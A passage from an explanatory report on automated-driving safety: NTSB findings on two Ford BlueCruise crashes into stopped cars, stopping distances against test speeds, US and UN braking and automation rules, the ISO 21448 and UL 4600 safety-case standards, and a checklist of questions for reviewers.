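The 160 m sight line is longer than the 100 m the example car would need to stop, which suggests that a system with enough range could have prevented the crash. However, a Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the stopped cars and may have hidden them. The log covers only the last two seconds, so investigators couldn't determine when the Genesis moved aside. If it moved aside less than 3.1 s before impact, the example car couldn't have stopped from that speed even with a perfect detector.

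The example car's constraint would have ruled out driving at 71 mph, because the car's detector finds stopped cars reliably only to 50 m at night. From that speed, the car would have hit the Elantra at about 24 m/s. At the posted 45 mph, it could have stopped in time, since it would have needed only 44 m.

Investigators named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause. They estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08, and concluded that she was probably using her phone. They listed her speed and Ford's poor integration of its speed-limiting feature with BlueCruise as contributing factors.

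A week earlier in San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a stationary Honda CR-V. Investigators again named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause, which they attributed this time to distraction, probably by the navigation screen. Here they did list the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. The module that should have stored the sensor data recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power, so it is unknown whether any sensor detected the Honda.

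### Test speeds and road speeds

Ford told investigators it wouldn't expect current systems combining radar and camera to brake for a stationary vehicle at highway speed in such conditions. However, the owner's manual gives the car's top speed as the upper limit for detecting vehicles, though it warns that darkness can reduce performance. The Mach-E had done well in safety ratings at the time, but those tests used much lower speeds. The last column applies the example car's stopping distance to each speed.

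| Speed | Where it comes from | Stopping distance on a dry road |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Top speed in US tests of automatic braking for a stopped car | 16 m |
| 50 mph | Top speed in the equivalent European test | 52 m |
| 71 mph | Philadelphia crash | 100 m |
| 80 mph | Highest speed for hands-free BlueCruise | 124 m |
| 113 mph | Highest speed for BlueCruise with hands on the wheel | 238 m |

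A pass at 25 mph shows that a car can detect and stop for an obstacle about 16 m away, but it doesn't test detection at 100 m, where a vehicle ahead covers far fewer pixels. Testing has since moved closer to real driving speeds. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US group that rates cars, raised its test speed to 43 mph in 2025. Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, now tests cruise control at up to 81 mph with a stationary vehicle ahead.

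NTSB investigators recommended that the US Department of Transportation issue guidelines for partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do. They asked Ford to keep emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use. Drivers could set the speed up to 20 mph above the limit, and the investigators asked Ford to reduce that margin. They also asked for driver monitoring that can recognise repeated short glances away and a phone held in the line of sight.

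Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum almost two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators called. The NTSB also recommends that new cars with partial automation notify the manufacturer of serious crashes and record alerts, faults and whether the system was available. Without these notifications and records, crash counts are hard to compare. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the partial-automation incidents reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, but its cars report crashes automatically far more often than those of other makers.

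Ford told CNN, in a report carried by the TV station KVIA, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". A system can have no such defects or failures, work as designed, and still not brake for a stopped car.

### What the rules require

The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, dates from May 2024. According to the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, the system must work at any forward speed above 10 km/h and below 145 km/h (90 mph). According to the NTSB, cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. Above that speed, they only have to brake, by an amount the standard doesn't specify. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) clarified the warning signals and corrected one pedestrian test.

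Braking can save lives even if it doesn't prevent the crash. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 62 mph and braking at 1 g (9.8 m/s²) has to start braking 146 ft before an obstacle to stop in time. A car travelling at 74 mph that starts braking at the same point would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, that reduction in speed cuts the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to under 1%.

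Most carmakers have to comply by September 1, 2029. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving this deadline to September 1, 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposed delay to preliminary tests in which 2025 models still had difficulty avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The test results are a good reason to doubt that current cars are ready, but they also mean that drivers can't yet rely on automatic braking at high speed.

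UN Regulation 157 links speed to detection range. It covers cars that drive themselves on motorways but may ask the driver to take over. The manufacturer must declare a forward detection range of at least 46 m for speeds up to 60 km/h, 75 m for 90 km/h, 90 m for 100 km/h and 150 m for 130 km/h. From 90 km/h up, these figures are close to the stopping distances for a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 5 m/s².

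With its daytime range of 80 m, the example car could declare a top speed of about 93 km/h. Its own limit is 101 km/h on a dry road but only 74 km/h on a wet one, so meeting the regulation's minimum range doesn't make the declared speed safe in rain. To address this, the regulation also requires the system to adapt its speed to the conditions.

UN Regulation 171 covers assistance systems under which the driver remains responsible, as with BlueCruise. It relies mainly on the manufacturer to describe the system's limits and on the system to keep the driver engaged. A reviewer therefore has to separately compare the permitted speed with the detection range.

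In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first international one of its kind. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists it as No. 185. Under the procedure in a United Nations (2026) notice, it won't take effect in countries that notify their disagreement. The forum also prepared a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which requires virtual, track and road tests, followed by monitoring in service, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

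According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. A safety case suits systems that can face more dangerous situations than any fixed list of tests can cover. It also makes the assessor's job harder, because a persuasive safety case can rest on weak measurements. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, a motoring federation, regards the rules as a beginning and not as definitive validation of the technology.

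### What a safety argument has to contain

Two voluntary standards give more detail on how to build such an argument. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even though no part has broken. Examples include a detector that misses a dark car at night and a driver who foreseeably stops paying attention. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers hardware and software faults.

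ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a vehicle ahead that suddenly moves aside, and test whether the system handles them. This reduces the number of known hazardous scenarios. They then use varied road driving, random simulation and reports from service to find scenarios that nobody had listed. They also have to set a criterion for acceptable remaining risk and show that the system meets it. The standard doesn't give a universal figure for that criterion.

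UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. For the example car, one claim might be that it can always stop for a stationary car in its lane. The argument would divide this into smaller claims about reaction time, braking capability, detection and the filter, each supported by its own measurements. The developer must address every topic on the standard's long lists or give a reason for leaving it out. The standard also requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a pass mark for driving performance.

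UL 4600 also requires the developer to keep checking the argument after release, using safety performance indicators. A useful indicator for the example car would be the share of stopped cars it first detects in daylight at less than 80 m. If that share exceeds the figure in the safety case, the detection claim no longer holds, even if the car hasn't crashed.

Neither standard can make up for missing data. If a developer wrongly assumes 6 m/s² of braking on every road, a well-organised safety case will still contain the error, so the reviewer has to trace each claim back to a measurement.

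### Questions for a reviewer

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the stated reaction time run from the obstacle becoming visible to full braking? | Tests of the camera and brakes, and a high percentile of the total delay in the busiest traffic |
| Does the braking figure hold in today's conditions? | Full stops on wet roads, on slopes and with a heavy load, compared with the car's own estimates |
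| Can the detector find a stopped car before braking has to begin? | Detection rates at that distance for each type of object, by day and night, with the number of independent approaches |
| How long do runs of missed detections last? | The lengths of recorded runs in each condition, including the longest |
| Do the error bounds include objects the detector never reported? | The original calculation, with each missed object counted as an infinite error |
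| Can drivers use the system at speeds beyond those tested? | The highest speed the software permits, beside the highest speed at which it passed with a stationary obstacle |
| What happens when no command satisfies the constraint? | Logs of every relaxed constraint and the fallback that followed |
| What do the controller and its checker share? | A list of common sensors, training data and settings, and the checker's miss rate on the controller's known failures |
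| Do warnings leave enough time to brake? | The time from each alarm to the last moment for braking, including alarms that came too late |
| Did the team test faults in combination and in a closed loop? | Simulations with delay, misses and low grip together, and track runs that confirm the simulator's results |
| Does the number of encounters support the claimed failure rate? | A count of independent, relevant encounters with the current software, and a definition of failure written before the test |
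| How often does the car brake for nothing? | The rate per 1,000 km, measured with the same thresholds as the miss rate |
| Would the developer learn of a crash and be able to explain it? | Automatic crash notification, and a log that starts well before the last moment for braking |
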